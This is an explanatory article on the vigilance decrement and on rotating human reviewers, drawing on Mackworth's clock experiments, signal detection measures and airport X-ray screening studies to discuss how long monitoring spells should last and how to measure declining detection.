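# Rotating human reviewers to counter fatigue and vigilance decline in monitoring tasks

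## What rotating reviewers means and why monitoring performance falls

Rotating reviewers means relieving people who watch for rare events after a set time, before their attention slips. The event may be a weapon in a bag, a tumour on a scan or a harmful action by an AI agent. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* that rules require a break every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening and every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical cancer screening. Such rules are based on the vigilance decrement, a finding from experimental psychology that people detect fewer targets or respond to them more slowly as a monitoring session goes on. Psychologists have studied the decrement since the 1940s but still disagree about its cause and about how much of it occurs outside the laboratory, and the competing explanations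 imply different rotas.

Reviewer rotation limits a reviewer's time on task, which is how long, or over how many items, she has been reviewing since her last break or change of duty. For example, a screener at a security lane checks X-ray images of bags, almost none of which contain anything dangerous. After 20 minutes, a colleague takes over and she rests. This ends her spell, meaning one unbroken period of reviewing by one person. In task rotation, her supervisor instead sends her to search bags by hand. This also ends the spell, but it is aimed particularly at monotony, and she keeps working.

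Shift rotation is different from rotating reviewers to keep each spell of monitoring short. It changes the hours a reviewer works from one set of days to the next, such as from mornings to nights, which can disrupt sleep and the body clock. A schedule with short spells can still cause these problems. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), reports that alertness rises and falls over the day and that sleep loss worsens the vigilance decrement, especially on demanding tasks. A reviewer may therefore miss more in twenty minutes of monitoring at four in the morning than in twenty minutes at ten.

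### Mackworth's clock

The half-hour limit goes back to the Second World War. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their scopes for blips that indicated German submarines. Although they were extensively trained and highly motivated, they missed more and more blips as the watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on workload, describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth for an explanation. He first set out to determine how long an operator's radar shift should be.

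Mackworth built a stand-in for the radar. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved like a clock hand round a plain white surface, taking one equal step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the observer's only task was to report these double jumps. They were very rare. Shalev gives a rate of 12 in 20 minutes, or about one step in 100, whereas io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, or about one in 150.

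Some of Mackworth's observers watched for two hours without a break. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that their accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first 30 minutes and then declined more gradually. Others watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and watched for another half-hour, and the break fully restored their performance. Mackworth also tried remedies other than rest. In one version, observers kept watch while waiting for instructions by telephone. The waiting lowered their performance overall, but detection rose sharply after a call at the one-hour mark urged them to try harder. In another version, a second display showed an aircraft that would enter a "danger zone" after an hour, and Mackworth warned observers to expect more signals then. The warning had no effect. Feedback on performance did help, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate,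 2025), a history of the research.

Mackworth advised limiting watches to 30 minutes wherever a task demands constant vigilance. His experiment supports this less directly than its fame suggests, because his split session contained only one break, while a real rota repeats the cycle through a whole shift. The break was also as long as the watch, so copying the arrangement exactly would require two people for every post.

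Later work found that most of the loss occurs before the half-hour mark. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for simple visual signals. When the signal did not require the eyes to follow movement, the loss was rapid, small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed to eye fatigue as well as failing attention. Another of his reviews, cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, found that at least half of the final loss occurred within the first 15 minutes. If that is right, a 30-minute limit spares a reviewer the long period of low performance but not the steep drop before it. Avoiding that drop would require handovers well under 15 minutes apart.

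Teichner had little faith in the data he pooled. Most investigators reported detections in blocks of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which hides the minutes when performance changes fastest, and few had properly measured how well their observers could detect the signal before the watch began. He called the decline "more presumed than established". The curve is also an average across people. Hemmerich and colleagues report that a steep early fall with a long tail fits group data well but rarely fits individuals, so a single time limit based on the average may suit few reviewers.

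### Two ways of missing more targets

A falling number of detections can mean two different things, which a hypothetical example helps to separate. Suppose a screener checks 1,000 bags, 20 of which contain a knife. The prevalence, or the share of items that contain a target, is 2 percent. She reports 18 of the knives, giving her 18 hits, two misses and a hit rate of 90 percent. She also stops 49 of the 980 harmless bags, a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

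An hour later, on a similar batch, she reports only 16 knives. If her false alarms have also fallen, from 49 to about 18, she can still tell knives from umbrellas as well as before, but she now wants more evidence before she says "knife". Psychologists call this a stricter response criterion. If her false alarms have stayed at 49 or gone up, her ability to tell the two apart, called discriminability or d′, has dropped. The distinction comes from signal detection theory, a general account of how people decide whether a faint or ambiguous signal is there.

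The difference between a shift in criterion and a loss of discriminability matters when drawing up a rota. A fresh colleague with a looser criterion will catch more knives but also stop more harmless bags. A supervisor might get much the same result by telling the first screener to report whenever in doubt, but such an instruction cannot restore discriminability, the ability to tell bags with knives from harmless ones.

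Psychologists have disagreed about which of the two changes since 1963, when two of the earliest experiments to apply the theory had opposite results. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of d′, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who used a clock hand that occasionally paused, found that d′ fell. Klein and Feltmate trace the debate since then. To resolve it, Parasuraman proposed in the late 1970s that d′ falls only when items come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In his experiment, people listened either for a tone inside a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than the rest, at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations, but d′ declined only for the louder tone at 30 a minute.

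See and colleagues (1995) gathered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of discriminability in the great majority of them, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted none. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss is a measurement artifact. In many modern tasks people make almost no false alarms, so a stricter criterion can lower hits but not false alarms, which looks the same as a loss of discriminability. They had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals and, for one group, added some animals without four legs as lures. When they compared only the targets with the lures, they found a shift in criterion but no loss of discriminability.

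Another possible explanation is that people sometimes stop paying attention. Someone whose mind wanders for a minute reports nothing, so hits and false alarms fall together, and the totals look like a mixture of a stricter criterion and poorer discriminability. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one analysis that found both of these changes as well as more lapses, and later analyses, using the same method, that supported only the stricter criterion and the lapses. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false alarm rates and lapses can produce a spurious loss of discriminability, but they consider it unwarranted to conclude that no kind of monitoring involves a real loss. Their view seems safer, given how much the tasks differ.

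### What the rival explanations imply for a rota

According to one family of theories, telling rare targets from a stream of near-identical items uses up limited mental resources faster than they recover. This fits the evidence that performance tends to decline more as the task becomes more demanding. The decline is steeper when items come faster, and people do worse when items arrive at irregular intervals, which deprives them of the tiny rests they would otherwise take between items. On this view, spells should be shorter when the task load (the number of items per minute) is higher, and reviewers need to rest between spells, because a similar search on another screen would keep using the same resources.

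The benefit of very short interruptions is hard to explain on this account. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate recount, a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced both the loss of detections and the slowing of responses. Mackworth's telephone call gave no rest at all. One defence is that brain cells called astrocytes hold a reserve of glycogen, a form of sugar, and might release it for a short burst of effort when the effort seems worthwhile. This would explain a brief recovery in someone whose ordinary supply was low. Hemmerich and colleagues say the idea needs much more evidence.

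A second group of theories attributes the decline to boredom. On this view, the task is too dull to hold reviewers' attention, so their minds wander or they work mindlessly. People report more off-task thinking as a session goes on, and in some studies they performed better when the task was more varied or when they had a second task at the same time. If boredom is the cause, switching to another duty should help about as much as resting, and making the monitoring more interesting might help more than shortening each turn.

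The evidence on busier posts is mixed, however. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch and found little or no decline over several hours. Jerison gave people three displays and found that detection declined from the first signal. Even in Adams's experiments, people missed many signals throughout, so performance can be stable but poor. Several theorists have therefore suggested that performance holds up best at a middle level of demand. One recent study found a marked decrement under low and high mental load and none in between, though Hemmerich and colleagues add that this pattern does not always replicate.

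More recent theories explain the decline without assuming that mental resources run out. In the resource-control account, those resources stay constant, but the mind wanders by default, and the control that keeps them on the task weakens over time. In the opportunity-cost model, performance declines because people continually, and largely unconsciously, compare carrying on with doing something more rewarding. In both accounts, people shift to ways of working that take less effort, which does little harm most of the time when targets are rare.

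To explain how reviewers might reduce their effort, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use the multiple-decision model of visual search, which comes from research on rare targets. In this model, as time passes, reviewers give up each search sooner and need more evidence before they report a target, while discriminability stays the same. The mammogram readers in their English study did become faster and recall fewer women for further tests. If the same thing happens at a monitoring post, replacing a tired reviewer with a rested one would make reviewing slower and more inclusive. False alarms would rise, but hits would rise only if the tired reviewer's shortcuts had been causing misses. Better feedback or higher stakes might have the same effect without rotating anyone, though in the work that Hemmerich and colleagues review, rewards have so far improved performance only briefly.

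Part of the shift may come from volunteers learning how often targets appear. According to Teichner, experimenters generally gave volunteers a short practice session with far more targets than the test. Volunteers would then begin the watch expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learnt the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this explanation. It found that people at first reported more targets than there were, and that their reports then moved towards the correct number. A screener who has worked at the same lane for five years has presumably learnt the rate already, so she should show less of this kind of decline. A rota can do little about what remains of it.

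Neither of the 2025 reviews endorses a single explanation. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will ever be enough, because several causes operate at once, in proportions that vary by task. Hemmerich and colleagues find some early support for the resource-control account but note that few researchers have tested it. Theory can therefore help in choosing what to try, such as shorter monitoring periods, a different duty or more feedback, but not in setting how many minutes a monitoring period should last.

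### How much of the decline belongs to the laboratory

Hancock has made the most radical criticism of this research. He calls the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a word doctors use for harm caused by treatment. He thinks people's performance declines because someone has imposed the vigil on them, and that this has more to do with how experiments are designed than with any limit of human attention. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars become worse at detecting critical events over time even in realistic conditions, and that similar declines appear in surveillance and military monitoring, though they concede that researchers need more lifelike tasks. Their reply is fair, but it covers only some kinds of work, since sitting in an automated car is also an imposed vigil in which the driver can't control the pace of events or look at them again.

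Mackworth's clock differs from much modern reviewing most in its pace and in how long signals last. The pointer moved every second whether or not the observer was ready, and a double jump was over at once. An X-ray image or a mammogram can stay on the screen until the reviewer has decided. Broadbent concluded in 1971, in a book that Klein and Feltmate summarise, that detections decline when signals are brief but not when they remain in view. Hemmerich and colleagues report that control over the pace also helps. The clock experiments are therefore a better guide to planning a rota for a live video feed than for a queue of stored images.

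Volunteers in a laboratory also know that nobody will die if they miss a double jump. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues emphasize this and cite evidence from medical imaging that people perform differently in experiments than in the clinic. They found four earlier studies of people doing their actual jobs, compared with 608 on the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline. A study of baggage screening found no difference in detection between 20-minute spells and spells of up to an hour. A study of Norwegian mammograms found a small decline in the cancers that readers detected. The other two studies, both on radar, had conflicting results. In the later one, researchers mixed simulated targets into live air traffic and saw no decline among 16 operators. The earlier one, the wartime report, put the drop at 30 minutes for operators searching for submarines and 45 minutes for those searching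 for aircraft, but it gives few details of its methods and omits the number of operators.

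## Measuring whether detection declines during a session

At most monitoring posts, nobody knows how many targets the reviewers miss. When an airport screener wrongly clears a bag, the miss leaves no record unless something happens later. To measure whether detection declines during a session, a supervisor therefore has to insert some known targets into the work at random. For each one, she records how long the reviewer had been working and how fast the work was going. She then plots hits and false alarms for successive blocks of the session, and fits a statistical model to check whether differences in the reviewers or the material explain any decline. Much of the experience with this procedure comes from airports, which already plant test items for quality control.

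### Planting test items

Airports call their version threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag while a screener inspects it. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that airports add these images to about 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who raises the alarm learns at once that the threat was fictional, and one who clears the bag learns that she missed it. The system records each decision. After a correct alarm, the screener checks the bag again without the added image because the bag may also contain a real threat.

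Planted items need to appear at random positions. If one came up in every fiftieth bag, screeners would learn to expect it, and if the harder ones clustered late in the session, screeners would miss more of them for reasons unrelated to fatigue. Experimenters can control the order more tightly in a laboratory. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, divided 864 images into 12 sets and varied the order of the sets across 71 airport screeners, so that each set came early for some and late for others. Everyone moved on to the next set after five minutes, and the experimenters scored only the first 24 images of each set, which even the slowest screeners had time to inspect.

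A planted item is useful only if finding it takes the same skill as finding a real one. At one international airport, screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, so they may sometimes have been spotting flaws in the projection. Buser compared four years of records from an airport with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted items were also more likely to find the smuggled ones, but they caught only about 80 percent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the planted ones. The detection rate for planted items therefore overstates how well screeners find real ones. This matters less for measuring a decline if the overstatement is the same early and late in a session. It may not be, since a tired screener might still notice a crude projection but miss a real knife.

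Covert tests are more realistic, but there are too few of them to plot detection against time on task. The same airport ran 1,194 in four years, compared with 1.2 million planted items. However, screeners get to know the planted items, which is probably why hit rates at the airport rose over the four years. Buser suggests replacing about a tenth of the stored images every year.

### Logging time on task and task load

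In Buser's four-month field study at an international airport, time on task started when a screener logged in to her workstation, and two sessions less than two minutes apart counted as one. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed decisions on 642,035 planted items over two years and measured time from the first recorded event of each session. Either method is workable, though both teams had to discard odd records, such as sessions that seemed to run on because somebody had not logged out. The two-minute rule also requires a judgement about what counts as a break. Even 30-second pauses can reduce the decline, so short gaps are worth logging even if they do not end a session.

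Task load must also be measured carefully, because detection may decline more steeply when people work faster. Buser used the average number of images per minute since the start of the session. Latscha and colleagues had only daily totals, so they divided the number of bags a screener inspected that day by her total screening time. A daily average combines busy and quiet periods, so it tends to obscure the effect of the busy ones.

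Neither measure distinguishes a high load caused by a long queue from one caused by a reviewer's choice to work fast. Where reviewers set their own pace, those who hurry their decisions raise their own task load and probably miss more as well. A link between high load and misses therefore does not prove that a long queue caused the misses. Logging queue length along with the number of items reviewed would help settle this.

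### Comparing blocks and fitting a model

The supervisor next divides the spell into blocks and plots the hit rate and the false alarm rate for each. Wide blocks hide rapid changes, as Teichner complained of the early laboratory studies, but narrowing them leaves fewer targets in each. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) planned a study for the agency that runs US airport checkpoints. About 240 officers would inspect bags for two hours without a break. The researchers chose five-minute blocks, and they were ready to widen them to ten minutes if necessary, because at ten seconds a bag, with threats in 9.9 percent of bags, each officer would see only about three threats in five minutes.

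To measure false alarms, Speed and colleagues X-rayed every threat bag a second time with the threat removed. The two images are nearly identical apart from the threat, which makes the comparison fairer than one with an unrelated harmless bag.

The plot pools everybody's results, so the supervisor also needs a model that allows for differences between reviewers and between sessions. Both airport teams used a logistic mixed model. If p is the probability that a reviewer reports a planted item, the model is

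log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁T + b₂L + b₃TL + controls + u + v

T is time on task and L is task load, both measured as differences from their averages. u is how far a reviewer tends to score above or below the rest, and v is the same for a session. A negative b₁ means hits decline over the session at an average load, and a negative b₃ means the decline is steeper when the load is high. Buser controlled for the date and time of day, and Latscha and colleagues controlled for the time of year. The supervisor can fit the same model to false alarms.

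The analysis needs to account for differences between people. In Buser's field study, differences between screeners explained about 10 percent of the variation in hits, and differences between sessions explained another 3 percent. Time on task, task load, date and hour together explained less than 2 percent. Both airport models include a term for each screener's overall level but none for how quickly each screener declines. If some people tire fast and others hardly at all, such a model overstates the certainty of the average decline. Adding a separate rate of decline for each reviewer would correct this, given enough reviewers to estimate it.

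### Telling caution from poorer discrimination

With both rates for each block, the supervisor can work out whether a fall in hits comes from a stricter response criterion or from a loss of discriminability. She first converts each rate into a z score, which is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 10 percent becomes −1.28. She then calculates discriminability, d′, and the criterion, c:

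d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A c of 0 means that the reviewer has no bias towards flagging or clearing items, and a positive c means that she leans towards clearing them.

Suppose that a reviewer's results early and late in a spell are as follows.

| Block | Hit rate | False alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false alarm rate) | d′ | c |
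|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 10% | 1.28 | −1.28 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Late | 85% | 6% | 1.04 | −1.55 | 2.59 | 0.26 |

The reviewer's miss rate has risen from 10 to 15 percent, but her d′, which measures how well she distinguishes targets from harmless items, has not fallen. By this measure, she has only become more reluctant to report items. Telling her to report more of the doubtful ones might therefore help as much as replacing her with a fresh colleague, and it would require fewer staff. Either remedy would also return false alarms to their earlier rate. Among 1,000 items with 20 targets, going back to the early rates means finding one more target and stopping about 39 more harmless items. A fall in d′ would have been a stronger reason to relieve her.

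The formulas give no usable value when a reviewer finds every target or makes no false alarms, because the z score is then infinite. Buser and colleagues used a standard correction, the log-linear rule, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of items they are counted from. A perfect score in a block with three planted items then becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5 percent, whereas 30 out of 30 becomes 98 percent. Blocks should therefore contain similar, and preferably large, numbers of planted items.

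### Why some researchers prefer da for X-ray images

Signal detection theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that a target is present. The amounts for harmless items form one bell curve, and those for items with targets form another, further up the scale. The usual formula for d′ measures the distance between the two peaks and assumes the curves are equally wide. For X-ray images, the target curve seems to be wider. One possible reason, mentioned by Buser, is that prohibited items vary greatly in how easy they are to recognise.

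Researchers began to doubt the assumption when they compared searches for common and rare targets. With rare targets, people worked faster and yet their d′ went up, which Buser and colleagues find implausible. They prefer an index called da, which includes the ratio of the two widths, s:

da = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

The parameter s is the slope of the line produced by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false alarm rate) as the criterion shifts. When s is 1, da equals d′. Buser and colleagues estimated s at 0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.89, by comparing the same screeners at two levels of prevalence. This method assumes that prevalence does not affect discriminability, so it cannot prove this assumption. Better support for it comes from earlier experiments that shifted people's criterion by instruction or asked how confident they were,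 which also gave slopes of around 0.6.

The worked example leads to a different conclusion when da is used instead of d′. With a slope of 0.6, da falls from 2.49 early in the session to 2.39 late. The reviewer has still become more cautious, but she also appears slightly worse at telling targets from harmless items. If she relaxed her criterion until her false alarms were back at 10 percent, she would find about 88.5 percent of the targets instead of 90. A supervisor of X-ray screeners who relied on d′ would miss this small loss. However, where the two curves are equally wide, da with a slope of 0.6 would suggest a loss that had not occurred. If nobody has estimated the slope, it seems sensible to calculate both measures and distrust any conclusion that depends on which one is used.

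### How many planted items it takes

Harmless items are plentiful, so the shortage of planted items is what limits the precision of the comparison. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of planted items needed in each block is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the hit rates in the two blocks.

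| Fall in hit rate | Planted items per block | Reviewed items per block at a 2% planting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 | 34,000 |
| 90% to 87% | 1,770 | 88,500 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,750 | 740,000 |

Distinguishing a detection rate of 90 percent from one of 87 percent takes about 1,770 planted items in each block. At five items a minute, a ten-minute block contains 50 items, one of them planted, so the supervisor would need records from about 1,770 reviewing spells.

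Even large studies can be unable to detect small declines. The 240 officers in the plan by Speed and colleagues would have seen about 720 threats in each five-minute block, enough to detect a fall of five percentage points but not of three. Buser and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not have confirmed a fall of two points. When a study reports no significant decline, the reader therefore needs to know how large a decline it could have detected.

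The formula also assumes that results for planted items are independent, but results from the same person tend to be similar. In the data of Latscha and colleagues, differences between screeners and sessions accounted for about a tenth of the variation not explained by measured conditions. Comparing the same reviewers in the early and late blocks largely removes the effect of differences in their general skill, but not differences in how fast they tire. Thousands of planted items from five people would therefore still be a poor guide to how a sixth will perform. Comparing separate groups of reviewers on different rotas generally takes even more data.

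Ranking reviewers by their overall hit rate takes far fewer items. Buser found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. She considers this enough to divide screeners into two groups, but recommends at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for them, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 items, according to the standard formula for lengthening a test, which fitted her data well. More items are needed as planted items become easier, and by the end of the four years it took 205 to reach 0.7.

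Measuring a separate curve of decline for each person is much harder. Each screener at that airport saw an average of 345 planted items in half a year. At that rate, one screener would need about five years to see the 3,540 items required to detect a drop from 90 to 87 percent, even if every item appeared in the two blocks being compared.

### Rare targets and the effect of planting more

Raising the planting rate from 2 to 10 percent would cut the number of reviewed items from 88,500 to 17,700 per block, but it would also change how people review. Reviewers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment by Buser and colleagues, the same screeners searched bags on two occasions, once with a threat in half the bags and once with a threat in one of eight. When threats were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share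 of them and stopped fewer harmless bags, which is what a stricter criterion would produce.

This adjustment took time. The experimenters had told the screeners how common threats would be, but between the first 20 minutes and the next 20, false alarms still fell when threats were rare and rose when threats were common. They then levelled off. A criterion that tightens during the first 40 minutes may therefore show that people are learning the prevalence, as Teichner suspected of laboratory volunteers, rather than tiring. Planting threats at a steady rate for some weeks before measuring should remove much of this problem.

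Planting also raises the prevalence that reviewers experience. If one bag in 10,000 really contains a weapon and the software adds a weapon to 2 percent of bags, the screener sees a weapon about once in every 50 bags. Airports want this because it makes screeners more willing to report threats and helps keep them motivated. However, a hit rate measured with planting is probably too high for the same post without it. If a supervisor plants items for a fortnight and then stops, the hit rate from that fortnight will probably overstate detection for the rest of the year. Supervisors also have to keep the planting rate the same in early and late blocks, or a change in prevalence may look like fatigue.

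### What can hide or imitate a decline

Letting reviewers stop when they feel tired can hide a decline in detection. Screeners in Buser's field study could work for up to an hour but were free to stop when they felt tired or could not concentrate, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes. Those still screening after 50 minutes probably felt able to continue. Suppose ten reviewers start with a hit rate of 90 percent. After half an hour, five of them drop to 80 percent, notice that they are tiring and leave. The other five still have a hit rate of 90 percent, so the later blocks show no decline.

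A mixed model does not fully solve this problem, because it cannot recover what the people who left would have missed if they had stayed. Buser asked screeners to write down why they had stopped early. They gave a reason for 436 of the 1,170 sessions, and in 129 of these they had chosen to stop. That is 11 percent of all sessions, enough to distort the results from the last blocks, when fewer people are still working. Setting the length of each spell in advance, preferably at random, avoids most of the distortion.

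Harder items may also come at certain hours, because passengers and their bags vary over the day. If most reviewers start their spells at the same time, late blocks will tend to contain particular kinds of bag. Staggering the starts weakens this link, and controlling for the time of day can remove part of what remains. Longer studies have the same problem with seasons. Between January and May, the screeners in Buser's study came to reject more bags and spend longer on each one. A control group that kept to 20-minute sessions showed the same changes, so the cause was probably the bags and not the longer sessions.

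Total rejections can also mislead. Many airport systems record how many bags a screener sends for a hand search but not how many of those bags were harmless. Suppose 60 of 1,000 bags contain something forbidden, mostly bottles of water. A screener finds 54 of them and wrongly stops 47 of the 940 harmless bags, which makes 101 rejections. Among the next 1,000 bags, only 20 contain something forbidden. She finds 18 and wrongly stops 49 of the 980 harmless bags, which makes 67 rejections. Her rejections fell by a third, but her hit rate stayed at 90 percent and her false alarm rate at 5 percent.

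Neither Buser's field study nor the one by Latscha and colleagues had actual false alarm rates, so neither could establish whether changes in hits came from the criterion or from discriminability. A supervisor can estimate the false alarm rate more closely by recording what each hand search finds. Buser recommends another solution, a newer kind of projection that shows the screener a stored image of a whole packed bag instead of adding a threat to the image of a passenger's bag. Some of the stored bags can be harmless, and the share of these that the screener stops is her false alarm rate.

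## Setting a time limit: evidence from airport X-ray screening

European Union law (Implementing Regulation 2015/1998) allows an airport screener to review X-ray images for at most 20 minutes at a stretch. The screener must then spend at least 10 minutes away from the images, either resting or doing another job at the checkpoint. US airports have generally kept officers at the X-ray for about 30 minutes. Speed and colleagues planned their two-hour study to find the best length for a screening session.

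The European time limit does not seem to come from research on X-ray screening, and Buser and colleagues report that there is no clear evidence for it. Buser thinks it probably came from laboratory experiments on vigilance, but her source is a conversation with one airport security expert. When she and her colleagues published their own experiment in 2020, the limit was more than twenty years old, and they knew of only two published studies of how professional baggage screeners' performance changes during a session.

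A time limit taken from Mackworth's clock test may not suit baggage screening, because an X-ray image stays on the screen if the screener's mind wanders for a few seconds. Some targets, such as forgotten bottles of water, are also fairly common, although bombs almost never turn up in hand luggage.

Airports also have a practical reason to want longer spells. Many now put screeners in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, where they receive images from several lanes, so screeners have to walk there or back each time they change position.

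### An hour of screening in the laboratory

To test the rule, Buser and colleagues gave their 71 screeners an hour of simulated baggage to screen. One group had a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, in line with the rule, and the other worked the whole hour without a break. Everyone did the hour twice, three to five weeks apart, once with common threats and once with rarer ones.

Detection did not decline in either group. Discriminability, measured by da, rose slightly from the first 20 minutes to the second and then stayed level, possibly because the screeners were warming up or getting used to the simulator. Screeners who took breaks did no better on hits, false alarms, da or response criterion than those who worked straight through. Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) likewise found no difference between break schedules in an hour-long test of students.

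These results are evidence against a steep decline after 20 minutes, but weaker evidence against a gentle one, because the experiment could not have confirmed a fall of two percentage points. The test of whether the two groups diverged during the hour gave a p value of 0.09 for da, which does not show that breaks helped but does not rule it out either.

Screeners who worked without breaks did report more distress afterwards. This might eventually harm the performance of people who screen for an hour several times a day, but an experiment with two sessions cannot test that. The screeners without breaks also dealt with bags containing threats more quickly, even in the first 20 minutes, before anyone had taken a break. Buser suggests that knowing no break was coming may have caused some stress and sped them up. If so, announcing a longer spell could change how people work from the start.

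In a much longer experiment, Ghylin and colleagues (2007) had screeners search simulated bags for four hours. As Buser recounts, hits and false alarms both fell after the first hour, while a measure of discriminability did not change significantly. The screeners seem to have adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a threat. But Ghylin and colleagues compared whole hours, so their results can't help anyone choose between a 20-minute and a 40-minute limit.

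### Long spells and busy periods

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed four months of records on planted items from an Australian airport, where screeners worked for up to 30 minutes. They split the sessions at the median task load of 5.4 images a minute. The hit rate held steady in the quieter half but fell in the busier half. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that the hit rate in the busier half fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and to 87 percent after 30.

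The 2020 paper by Buser's group reports a smaller decline in the same study, of about two points, beginning after 10 minutes. The two summaries are compatible for the first 20 minutes but not for the next ten, which matter most for choosing between the European and American limits. If the hit rate did drop to 87 percent, the miss rate rose from 8 to 13 percent in those ten minutes.

The figure of 5.4 images a minute is a median, which splits any set of sessions into equal halves. It shows how busy that airport was and is not evidence that detection starts to suffer at that speed.

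In a field study, Buser and colleagues randomly assigned screeners at another international airport to long or short spells. They analysed results from 22 screeners who could work for up to an hour and 19 who kept to 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a remote room and had at most 20 seconds for each image. Together they inspected 436,512 images. The national aviation authority allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security was at risk.

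The average hit rate was 85.5 percent with long spells and 85.7 percent with short ones. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many bags they rejected or how long they took over each one. But the long spells averaged only 35 minutes, against 21 minutes for the short ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about a full hour. The screeners also varied so much that the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in hit rate extends about 4.5 points either way, judging by the published averages and standard deviations. Longer spells could have lowered the hit rate by several points without producing a statistically significant difference.

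The records from within the long spells are more informative because they show the same people at different times. Buser and colleagues fitted the logistic mixed model from the previous section, and its coefficients imply the following hit rates for an average screener around midday. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation below and above the average time on task, and "low" and "high" load are defined the same way.

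| Task load | Hit rate early in the spell | Hit rate late in the spell |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| Average | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| High | 86.9% | 81.4% |

The load made almost no difference to detection early in a spell, but late in a spell screeners' detection rate for planted items was about seven percentage points lower at a high load than at a low one. The small rise in detection at a low load may be due to chance, and the fall at an average load was not statistically significant.

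The article's text gives the wrong sign for the interaction between time on task and load, which could mislead anyone who reuses its results. The text reports a coefficient of +0.140, which would mean that a high load protects screeners from decline. The table reports an odds ratio (the factor by which the odds of a hit are multiplied) of 0.869, and the natural logarithm of 0.869 is −0.140. The negative value is the right one, because it fits the researchers' description of a decline at high loads only.

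Screeners inspected only about 15 percent of the images at a load this high. Those with long spells averaged about seven images a minute, judging by the numbers of images and sessions. Their typical session would therefore have fallen in the busier half of the Australian records, yet their hit rate did not decline significantly at that load. The two airports may differ in their passengers' bags, their scanners or the difficulty of their planted items. A supervisor should therefore define a high load from the records of her own post rather than use a number from another airport.

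### A slow decline within the legal limit

Latscha and colleagues could look for much smaller changes because their data covered 1,482 screeners and about a hundred times as many planted items as the 6,332 used in the model of long spells. Their screeners usually moved on after about 20 minutes, and the researchers discarded any session longer than 25 minutes. Even in these short sessions, the hit rate fell over time, and it fell faster when the load was high.

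Turning their result into percentage points takes an assumption. The coefficient for time on task is −0.025 for each standard deviation, but the article does not state how many minutes a standard deviation is. If the planted items were spread evenly over spells of 20 minutes, it would be about 5.8 minutes. For a small effect, the change in the hit rate p is approximately

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × b × (minutes elapsed / standard deviation in minutes)

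With a hit rate of 86.9 percent, this gives 0.869 × 0.131 × (−0.025) × (20 / 5.8), or about −0.01, so the hit rate falls by about one percentage point over 20 minutes at an average load, from roughly 87.4 to 86.4 percent. The same calculation gives a fall of about 0.6 points at a low load and 1.4 at a high one. If most spells were shorter than 20 minutes, the decline per minute was somewhat steeper.

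Load made less difference in these data than in the trial of long spells, perhaps because Latscha and colleagues had only daily averages. At an average load, the two studies agree better than their summaries suggest. Buser and colleagues describe the hit rate as stable at that load because the fall they estimated was not significant (p = 0.092). Converting that fall into a rate per minute again requires a guess, this time at the standard deviation of time on task. It would be about 10 minutes if every long spell had lasted 35 minutes, and about 17 if time on task had been spread evenly over a full hour. The estimated decline is then between 0.05 and 0.08 points a minute, compared with about 0.05 in Latscha and colleagues' data. Detection probably declines slowly at ordinary loads, and the smaller study had too few planted items to confirm it.

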